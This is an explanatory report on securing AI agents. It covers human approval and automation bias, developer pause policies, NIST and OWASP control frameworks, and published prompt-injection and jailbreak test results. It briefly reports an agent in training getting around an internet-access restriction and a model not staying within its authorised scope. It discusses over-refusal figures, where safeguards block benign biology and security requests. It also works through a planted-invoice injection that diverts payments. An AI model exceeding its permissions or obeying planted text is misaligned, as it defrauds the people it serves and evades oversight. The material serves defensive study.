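In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of them were trained specialists who could see the image and were free to disagree. They might have been more careful in a clinic, with a patient's health at stake, but they would also have had less time.

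Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. A manager who approves payments is closer to the second situation, because nearly all the payments are fine. A manager with 300 approvals to do in an hour also has only twelve seconds for each. The 10% miss rate in the three-layer example is therefore probably too low for this manager.

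*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI. Most of the experiments measured decisions in general, with no attacker and no duty to supervise, so they don't test Article 14 directly. But the results are consistent with the idea that a person improves the outcome by contributing something the AI lacks. For example, a manager who phones the supplier on a number from last year's contract adds information that neither the assistant nor the attacker controls, while rereading the assistant's summary adds very little.

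This may be part of why Microsoft's red team found that its testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. The approval screen should therefore show the account number from the supplier's record next to the one on the invoice, and leave out the assistant's reasons. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, and the firm could similarly add a few false payments to the queue each week. This would give the manager some to find and show how often the manager misses them.

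### The conditional pause

When no available safeguard is good enough, the remaining doctrine is a conditional pause, in which a company promises to stop training or releasing models if their abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. The technical part is simple. The company needs a training system that won't start the next run without a recorded approval, and a way to halt runs already under way. The doctrine assumes that the company can tell when it has passed the threshold, and that it will accept the disadvantage of stopping while its competitors continue.

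Anthropic's 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, allowed further development only of models whose risk after mitigation was "high" or lower, not "critical".

These promises had exceptions, and Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's changed between versions of its policy. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any case in which a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025.

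Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises at least its existing protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, but it now only recommends security at RAND's SL4, which would protect model weights against most state hackers. In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report in which it must explain why it decided to go ahead.

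Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
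- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured growth and competition.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. Williams and Freund say another problem with the old policy was that it gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic was blunter with Business Insider, attributing the policy change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

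Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have shown everybody that it took the danger seriously, and might have led governments to act. They don't expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

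Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter there quotes an earlier text that promised to delay development "if needed", and thinks it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". The commenter has a point, because whatever the footnotes allowed, Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading for more than two years. Williams and Freund say it failed to correct the impression.

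They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. An honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would abandon under pressure. That is a good reason to drop the old promise, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced it with so little that is binding. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals, which Anthropic could meet whatever its competitors did. A later version, 3.1, states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 adds some outside checks by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold it to its public mission, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

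Within months, both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, covered the training that prepares its newest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in some riskier kinds of training. In September OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reports that this followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. By the end of that month OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its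 authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

These pauses weaken both sides of the argument over version 3.0. The critics had reason to doubt that Anthropic would stop work without a promise that obliged it to, but it did. Competition didn't prevent either company from stopping, though it may have helped that both had trouble in the same summer. But the August pauses lasted weeks and covered particular kinds of work, whereas a developer waiting for SL5 might have to stop for years. All the pauses were also responses to something that had gone wrong or to a model misbehaving in tests, while the old policies promised to stop before that point. OpenAI said it would resume the training it stopped in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition nobody outside the company can check.

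## How does a written control become a technical safeguard?

Software cannot enforce the rule "a person must authorise any payment to a new account" until somebody at the firm with the e-mail assistant decides which accounts count as new, which program checks them, and what happens to a payment while the manager is on holiday. Several kinds of document help turn a written requirement into a working check. A control catalogue supplies the requirement, usually with blanks for the organisation to fill in. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. A crosswalk matches entries in one document with entries in another, so a firm that has met one requirement can see which others it may have met. A runtime specification describes how software should intercept an agent's actions while the agent is running and decide which to allow.

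What an organisation writes in a control's blanks affects what the control protects. AC-03(02) in SP 800-53 requires two authorised people to approve certain actions and leaves the organisation to list the actions. On paper, a firm that writes in "changes to the backup schedule" has completed the control as fully as one that writes in "payments to new accounts".

### NIST's overlays for AI

AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks, and many organisations already know how to put SP 800-53 controls in place and assess them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives this as the reason for adapting the existing catalogue to AI. NIST (2025) announced a concept paper for the overlays in August of that year. The project, now called COSIS, has five planned use cases:

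- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers, which would connect SP 800-53 with NIST's guidance on secure development and on misuse of powerful models

The e-mail assistant belongs in the single-agent category. According to ExecutiveGov, the concept paper's example of an agent is an office copilot that creates calendar entries, which is a similar system with less money at stake.

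As of its 20 October 2026 update, NIST's project page listed the concept paper and one annotated outline, for predictive AI, but no draft overlay. NIST had promised on its FAQ page to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the outline, it moved the target for the first two volumes to April to June 2026. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. A firm installing an agent now will have to do most of the adapting itself. It would have some freedom even with a finished overlay, because overlays are voluntary.

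The outline does show how an overlay will work. NIST (2026) starts from the attacks in AI 100-2 and looks for the SP 800-53 controls that address them. It then notes which controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the controls to the use case. The two use cases for predictive AI are a model that predicts from sensor data when a machine will fail, and a model that screens job applicants' CVs. The second model reads text from strangers, as the e-mail assistant does.

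The outline describes eleven controls in some detail and lists 48 more as candidates. The entry for least privilege (AC-06) is the most useful to an engineer. It extends the control to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests giving each training process, running service and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to named datasets and models.

The other entries leave more for the reader to work out. All eleven add guidance, but none changes the requirement itself, and only the one on vulnerability scanning (RA-05) fills in a value that the control leaves blank. It calls for scans when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model, and "at organization-defined intervals", so the organisation still has to choose the intervals.

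NIST also assumes that the organisation has already implemented the "moderate" baseline, the set of SP 800-53 controls for systems whose failure would do serious harm. A federal agency probably has, but a firm with twelve employees almost certainly hasn't, so the overlay would build on controls the firm lacks. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to this assumption.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also starting from the results an organisation should achieve. Its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 of these outcomes, such as managing the identities of users and services. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the outcomes and adds what is different about AI. It does this separately for securing AI systems, using AI in an organisation's own defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI,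 and gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 in each area. Megas and colleagues call setting the priorities "a subjective exercise", and a firm should feel free to disagree with them.

Two of the high priorities for securing AI systems apply directly to the e-mail assistant. Under PR.AA-01, the assistant should have its own traceable identity, so that the firm can tell its actions from those of the employee it works for. Under PR.AA-05, it should have only the permissions its role requires, under policies written for AI systems. Authentication (PR.AA-03) gets the lowest priority, with a note that standard practices apply. This seems right, because the assistant logs in like any other program and the risk comes from what it does after logging in.

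Megas and colleagues list SP 800-53 controls beside each outcome, copying them exactly from a crosswalk that NIST had already published. An auditor can therefore cite an official link between an outcome and a control. But the crosswalk serves every kind of system, so the controls listed for PR.AA-05 are the same whether or not the system uses AI, and only the advice next to them is specific to AI.

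The profile is still a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gives its status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists three working sessions held in April and May 2026, but no later draft.

### The European security standards

Europe has one finished standard in this area and another in preparation. ETSI, a European standards body, issued EN 304 223 in December 2025, based on a code of practice the UK government had published that January. The standard sets baseline security requirements under thirteen principles, covering an AI system from design to disposal, and assigns them to developers, system operators and data custodians. One requirement that fits the e-mail assistant closely is that an AI system's permissions on other systems must be limited to what it needs to function, and their risks must be assessed. This matches the engineering practice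 of least privilege, and the firm could use the same permission settings as evidence for both.

The draft standard, prEN 18282, comes from CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that the European Commission asked to write standards for the AI Act. It is meant to set out the technical detail of the Act's cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems, including the duty in Article 15(5) to address attacks such as data poisoning and model evasion. It would have greater legal effect than any NIST document because, under Article 40, once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal duties it covers.

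The "EN" in a standard's number doesn't give it this effect. A vendor could truthfully advertise conformity with EN 304 223, and a customer could easily mistake that for conformity with the AI Act. The customer should check whether the Official Journal cites the standard, and shouldn't copy clause numbers from prEN 18282 into a contract while it is still a draft.

### OWASP's crosswalk and Agent Control Standard

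OWASP (2026) lists two resources dated 1 September 2026 that cover the remaining instruments. The GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk connects OWASP's guidance on generative AI with established frameworks for security, risk and compliance. It could save a firm a good deal of work but, like any crosswalk, it could also provide official-looking links for a badly implemented control.

The Agent Control Standard is a runtime specification donated to OWASP, which describes it as taking the project's existing guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement". Software of this kind generally sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent tries to release a payment, the enforcement layer checks the request against a policy and passes it to the payment system only if the policy allows. The model doesn't control this check, so the policy still applies if the model has been fooled. Steve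 Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models, recommends assuming that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access, decide and do.

A common specification would help most when a firm uses agents from different vendors, since it could write one payment policy and apply it to all of them. The firm would still have to choose a suitable limit, because an enforcement layer will apply a limit of $50,000 just as it would one of $500. OWASP's announcement quotes the head of one sponsor, WitnessAI, calling the standard an important step, but gives no test results.

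### One payment, from the threat to the evidence

The invoice with the planted bank account shows how these documents fit together. The text leads the assistant to attempt a payment that nobody at the firm authorised, and the firm wants to find the right entry for it in each classification:

- NIST AI 100-2: indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), under integrity
- MITRE ATLAS: the indirect form of LLM prompt injection (AML.T0051.001)
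- OWASP's list for language models: prompt injection (entry 1), with excessive agency (entry 3) if the assistant can release money by itself
- OWASP's list for agents: goal hijack (ASI01), and tool misuse (ASI02) because the assistant uses a legitimate payment tool to do harm

Matching entries across the taxonomies is fairly easy. OWASP publishes mappings from its list for language models to ATLAS and to its list for agents, and the names are similar enough that a reader can find the matching NIST entry without a published mapping.

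Getting from the attack to a control is harder, because none of the eleven worked controls in NIST's outline is labeled with an attack number for prompt injection, as expected in an overlay for predictive AI. The firm therefore has to compare the wording of the controls with the safeguards it is considering. In the table, "published" means that NIST's crosswalk lists the control under PR.AA-05, the outcome on access permissions. "Inferred" means that the link rests only on comparing the wording.

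| Technical safeguard | SP 800-53 control | Basis of the link | Assurance evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trusted from untrusted content: the part that reads invoices has no tools and passes on only fixed fields | SI-10, Information Input Validation; AC-04, Information Flow Enforcement | Both inferred | The design, plus results of tests with planted text, including the number of attempts |
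| Scoped credentials, which can prepare a payment but can't release it or edit supplier records | AC-06, Least Privilege | Published | Permission settings, and a record of refused attempts |
| A payment limit that the payment system enforces | AC-03, Access Enforcement; AC-25, Reference Monitor | AC-03 published; AC-25 inferred | The limit's change history, and a test that splits one payment into many |
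| An approval gate for new accounts | AC-05, Separation of Duties; AC-03(02), Dual Authorization | AC-05 published; AC-03(02) inferred | A named approver for each released payment, and the share of planted false payments the approver caught |
| A log that the assistant can't alter | AU-02, Event Logging; AU-09, Protection of Audit Information | Both inferred | Ten payments traced from invoice to release, and a failed attempt to change an entry |

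Even the published links connect a control only with access permissions in general. In every row, the firm itself has to connect prompt injection to access permissions.

The firm separates the content by splitting the assistant into two parts. One part reads the invoice and returns the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the account. The other part has the tools but never sees the original text. If the invoice contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward a price list, that sentence is not passed on, because it fits none of the fields. The false account number still gets through, because it fits the account field. At that point the attack is no longer a prompt injection but an ordinary fraudulent invoice, so the second part has to compare the account with the supplier's record and send any mismatch to a person.

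**Scoping the assistant's credentials** protects that comparison, which is worthless if the assistant can edit the record. The payment system should recognise the assistant by its own identity and refuse both the edit and the release, regardless of the model's output. This safeguard has the best evidence of the five, because an auditor can confirm it from the permission settings.

Suppose the payment system limits payments to each supplier to $2,000 a week, and the firm takes three weeks to notice a fraud. An attacker who diverts one supplier's payments can then steal at most $6,000. But if the attacker adds ten invented suppliers to the records, the loss can reach $60,000 without any payment breaking the limit. A second limit of $5,000 a week on combined payments to accounts less than a month old would hold the loss to $15,000, however many suppliers the attacker invents.

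Where the firm enforces the limit matters as much as the amount. AC-25 requires a mechanism that is tamperproof, always runs, and is small enough to analyse and test completely. A few lines of code in the payment system can meet these requirements, but a sentence in the assistant's instructions can't, because planted text that changes what the model does may also change how it treats the limit.

If the manager approves "invoice 4471" but the assistant can still change the account afterwards, the money could go to an account the manager never saw. The payment system should store the amount and account with the approval and refuse to release a payment that differs from them. AC-03(02) also requires two authorised people, and the assistant that prepares the payment isn't a person. On a strict reading, a firm with one approver therefore hasn't met the control, although the approval step is still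 useful.

**Logging.** The log should record the action the assistant requested, the identity it used, the approver, the result and the text the model had read. Firms may be tempted to leave out the text because it takes up space and contains other people's correspondence, but without it nobody can classify the incident. For instance, a payment caused by planted text isn't a control incident under the US agencies' definition, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes, and an investigator with only a list of payments and approvers couldn't distinguish it from one that is. There isn't yet a settled standard for such logs. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, should change for AI, including what to record about the origin of data and what investigators would need as evidence.

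### What gets lost in the mapping

A crosswalk can map an outcome to too many controls to be informative. NIST's crosswalk lists twelve controls under PR.AA-05, including those for wireless access and mobile devices, which are irrelevant to an invoice assistant. It lists 40 controls under ID.IM-02, the outcome on learning from security tests, and these include the general policy control from each of the catalogue's twenty families. Such lists are a fine place to start looking for controls, but they are weak evidence of compliance because almost any security programme could claim to meet part of them.

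The same thing happens when one control serves many threats. NIST's outline links least privilege to attacks that poison a model or its training data. For the e-mail assistant, least privilege works against prompt injection and limits the damage from a misread digit. If the firm's register has the line "AC-06: implemented", a reader can't tell which of these threats the firm had in mind. The firm might have restricted who can retrain a model and never looked at the assistant's access to the bank account.

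Reducing a paragraph to a number also loses some of the reasoning. In the outline, the guidance on real-time monitoring, SI-04(02), covers poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information about the model, but lists only the attack number for model extraction. Anyone who searches the overlay by attack number for controls against poisoning will miss it. The guidance on analysing the impact of changes, CM-04, warns that a minor change in configuration can introduce bias or drift. Neither requires an attacker, but AI 100-2 has no numbers for accidents, so the entry's only number is for evasion. The outline is an early draft and NIST may well add the missing attack numbers, but the gap for accidents comes from the method. An overlay that begins with a list of attacks cannot link a control to the assistant that splits a payment to meet a deadline, even though the payment limit in the table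 would catch it.

A control whose wording seems to fit a threat can mislead a firm more than having no matching control. Under SI-03(08), NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as security software looks for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a form. Database commands have a fixed grammar, and programmers can keep commands and data in separate channels, but "Please use our new account from now on" is an ordinary English sentence that honest suppliers send every week. A firm could therefore install a scanner that fully satisfies the control and never catches the invoice. NIST wrote the advice for predictive models, where it makes more sense, but a firm that borrowed it for an assistant couldn't tell that from the control's name.

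Some entries may have no safeguard. No control in SP 800-53 removes the underlying weakness, which is that the model receives instructions and data together and can't reliably tell them apart. Every control in the table either narrows what reaches the model or limits what happens after an attack succeeds. Similarly, no setting prevents a manager from approving a convincing fraud, though the catalogue offers training and the firm can measure how often the manager errs. A register should be able to record "no known safeguard, loss limited to $15,000", but many have only a box for the control's number, which encourages people to find one.

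### One set of controls for risks and laws

A firm that operates in several places might have to do all this separately for each law. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) propose a common set of 42 controls, compared with 247 in the AI Controls Matrix. They link the controls to about 50 risk scenarios of 15 types, and to requirements from laws and standards. All three work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

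The EU AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Eisenberg and colleagues restate this requirement in simpler language and link it to a control called "Establish AI system documentation framework". The same control helps meet requirements in the Colorado AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and it addresses risk scenarios such as users relying on a system too much or too little. An organisation then adds a "configuration", which is the set of specific tasks required by the laws that apply to it and by how it uses the system. New York City's law on automated hiring tools maps to a general control on fairness testing, but the configuration must include a calculation of disparate impact, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups.

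This makes sense for compliance, where much of the work is putting the same document under several headings. The link from controls to risks is looser, as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that a control reduces each risk linked to it by a "non-negligible" amount, which depends on the implementation and context. So the firm can use the framework to see that access control is relevant to its problem, but not to work out whether it will stop one in ten diverted payments or nine in ten.

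Their simplified guidance for access control has the same gap. It lists as evidence written policies, the configuration files for each role, authentication and audit logs, and records of reviews. The firm could produce all of these for an assistant whose role includes releasing payments, and an auditor would find the file complete, but the planted invoice would still trigger a payment. Adding a record of what happened when someone tested the assistant with such an invoice would close most of the gap.

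Eisenberg and colleagues validate the framework by mapping it to the Colorado AI Act. This is a reasonable test of whether its 42 controls can cover a law they weren't all written for, but it doesn't test whether any of them reduces harm.

### Does one taxonomy cover every incident?

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) tries to connect threats to financial losses as well as to controls. Its nine domains are misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. The domains list 53 sub-threats, although the method section gives the total as 52. Each domain maps to kinds of loss, such as lost integrity or legal costs.

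The firm could use this to decide how much money to set aside. It would estimate how many diverted payments to expect in a year and how large they might be, then simulate thousands of years to see how much it would lose in the bad ones. "A one-in-twenty chance of losing over $40,000" is more useful to a manager than a red square on a chart, provided the estimates are based on decent figures.

Huwyler's boldest claim is that the taxonomy had a category for all 133 incidents classified from the AI Incident Database. If this result is taken at face value, the same 3/n rule used for shutdown tests would imply that the taxonomy fails for fewer than about 2.3% of such incidents.

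The details support much less than that. Huwyler gives counts for only three domains, with 81 incidents of misuse, 36 of unreliable outputs and 7 in the supply chain. These add up to 124 of the 133 incidents, so nine have no stated domain. The method section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. But the results cover May to November 2025, rank misuse first at 61%, and describe the count for biases as low. The two passages may describe different samples, but both report 133 incidents.

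Huwyler doesn't report a second coder either, so we don't know whether another coder would have made the same choices. This matters because the domains overlap. "Oracle/Extraction Attacks" is a sub-threat under adversarial attacks and "Model Extraction/Theft" is a sub-threat under intellectual property, so two coders could put the same model theft in different domains and both report full coverage.

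A taxonomy can reach 100% coverage just by having broad categories. One with a single category, "something went wrong", would cover every reported incident. Huwyler's misuse domain includes any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", and a coder could count many kinds of incidents as "unintended". The taxonomy also wasn't independent of the test, since Huwyler used the same database to decide which sub-threats to put first.

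The taxonomy covers some of the e-mail assistant's failures, but not all of them. The planted invoice is covered because prompt injection is a sub-threat of misuse. The misread digit fits the definition of unreliable outputs, which includes non-factual outputs that nobody manipulated, although none of that domain's five sub-threats describes it well. The payment that the assistant splits to meet a deadline doesn't properly fit anywhere. Nobody misused or attacked the assistant, its output was neither illogical nor false, and its performance hadn't drifted. This case is enough to refute a claim that the taxonomy is complete, and the omission is awkward because the taxonomy, according to its subtitle, covers agentic AI.

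The links to controls also need checking. Huwyler connects poisoning with control 6.3.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 and drift with control 6.4.1, but the standard's annex has no controls with those numbers. A firm that copied them into its register would have no control text to show an auditor who asked for it.

A fairer test of coverage would use incidents reported after the taxonomy was finished. Two people would separately classify each incident down to the sub-threat, with "none of these" as an allowed answer.

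## How well do the safeguards work when tested?

The firm's register now lists five safeguards against the planted invoice, but nobody has recorded how many such invoices would still end in a payment. To find out, somebody has to attack the system and count the attempts and the successes. They also have to count the legitimate jobs that the safeguards block, because a filter that rejected every invoice would stop every attack but also every legitimate payment. Published tests usually include the attack success rate, but fewer include the number of legitimate jobs blocked.

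### NIST's hijacking tests

In January 2025, NIST staff at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to planted instructions. They used AgentDojo, an open-source test kit with simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each trial, the agent encountered planted instructions while doing an ordinary task. The attack succeeded if the agent carried them out.

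According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest of the kit's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, to develop attacks against this model. They built the new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so the results would reflect tasks not used in development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

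The same model resisted 89% of attacks in the first measurement but only 19% when the attacker was prepared. A firm that had seen only the first result would have overestimated how well its agent could resist a prepared attacker. The model is now two years old, so neither rate describes a current product, but the gap is still a good reason to ask who chose the attacks in any test.

CAISI also tried five planted tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the tasks would have succeeded by the 25th try, so some must have been much harder to trigger than others. The average also combined tasks of very different severity, such as a harmless e-mail to a stranger and a ransom demand, which is why CAISI recommends looking at each task separately.

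### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Developers can train a model against any attack that is already public, so a fixed test becomes easier over time. Attackers may still find the model no harder to beat, because they keep looking for attacks that work. A public competition in late 2025 showed how much test results also depend on where the attacks came from.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $40,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also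 kept it out of its final answer to the user. In those scenarios, a diverted payment that the agent reported to the user wouldn't have counted, even if the money had been lost.

Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who used only the Qwen3 VL attacks would have measured an attack success rate of zero for Opus 4.5, even though competitors had successfully attacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

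The competition may overstate the danger in other ways. Competitors could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a criminal who sends an invoice has to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the competitors weren't running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests because people adapt to the model they are attacking. Gray Swan has repeated this one, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

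Repeated attempts also matter. The figures in this table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, attacks that Gray Swan rated very strong | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
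| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Opus 4.5 has a single-attempt attack success rate of 4.7% in this test, compared with 0.5% in the competition. The rate is probably higher here because this test began with attacks already known to be strong, while the competition counted every participant's failed experiments. Both numbers are correct, but a vendor could quote whichever suited it.

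NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.), treats the problem as a theoretical one too. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a cipher would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe is very hard, but there is no comparable proof for the defences of language models. Some methods for predictive models come with guarantees, but these tend to reduce accuracy or increase computing time, and they cover only limited changes to an input. An attacker can reword an English sentence in any number of ways. AI 100-2 therefore suggests that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed wherever a model reads untrusted text, and limit what a successful injection can do.

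### Training the model to resist

The most direct safeguard is to train the model to ignore planted instructions and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with an automated attacker that searched for weaknesses throughout training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in OpenAI's own tests.

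In a test using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test on a version with safeguards enabled, so the improvement may not be due entirely to training.

Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 5's 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% in the Astra test but 20.0% after 15 attempts in the Opus 5 figures quoted by Schneier on Security, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings. Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra, since its rate was a tenth of Sol's, while Astra's was about a third of Sol's.

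Training against misuse by users also produced large gains on fixed tests. Astra refused 98.2% of adversarial prompts about severe biological harm, while Sol refused 10.3%. OpenAI had generated the prompts to get past earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which somewhat reduces the risk that Astra had just learned the test.

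In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrongly refused only 2.2% of ordinary biology requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol.

Better training makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. Several hours might discourage a casual attacker, but probably not a criminal who expects to use the jailbreak for months.

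### Classifiers on what goes in and out

A classifier is a separate model that reads what enters or leaves the main model and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic tested its browser agent, whose safeguards include classifiers for untrusted content, against an automated attacker. The attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Each rate in the table is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

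| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards stopped hardly anything, while the improved ones stopped most of what the model alone would have let through. A register entry reading "prompt injection filter: installed" would have been true in both cases, so it would not have shown this difference.

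Later results vary just as widely. VentureBeat reports that with Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. With Opus 4.6 on a screen-based system, they only reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule, that result is still compatible with failure in about 2% of similar scenarios, and the rule doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

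Classifiers and refusals also block people with honest reasons for asking. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave Astra's safeguarded version a set of biology requests, some of which it thought the model should refuse. OpenAI reports the results:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 such requests are harmful. Astra would refuse about 17 more of the harmful requests than Sol, but also about 366 more of the benign ones. That is about 22 more wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. The share of harmful requests is invented, and SecureBio's questions aren't a sample of real traffic. This tradeoff may be acceptable if one answer could help somebody start an epidemic, but it would be unreasonable for a filter on supplier invoices, where wrongly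 blocking a message leaves a supplier unpaid and stops a delivery.

The safeguards hinder people much more when their legitimate work looks like an attack. Security staff often have to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard safeguards and 92% for users in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, who get wider permissions after passing a check. Checking who is asking restores most of the usefulness, but it works only while nobody steals a trusted user's account.

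### Limits enforced outside the model

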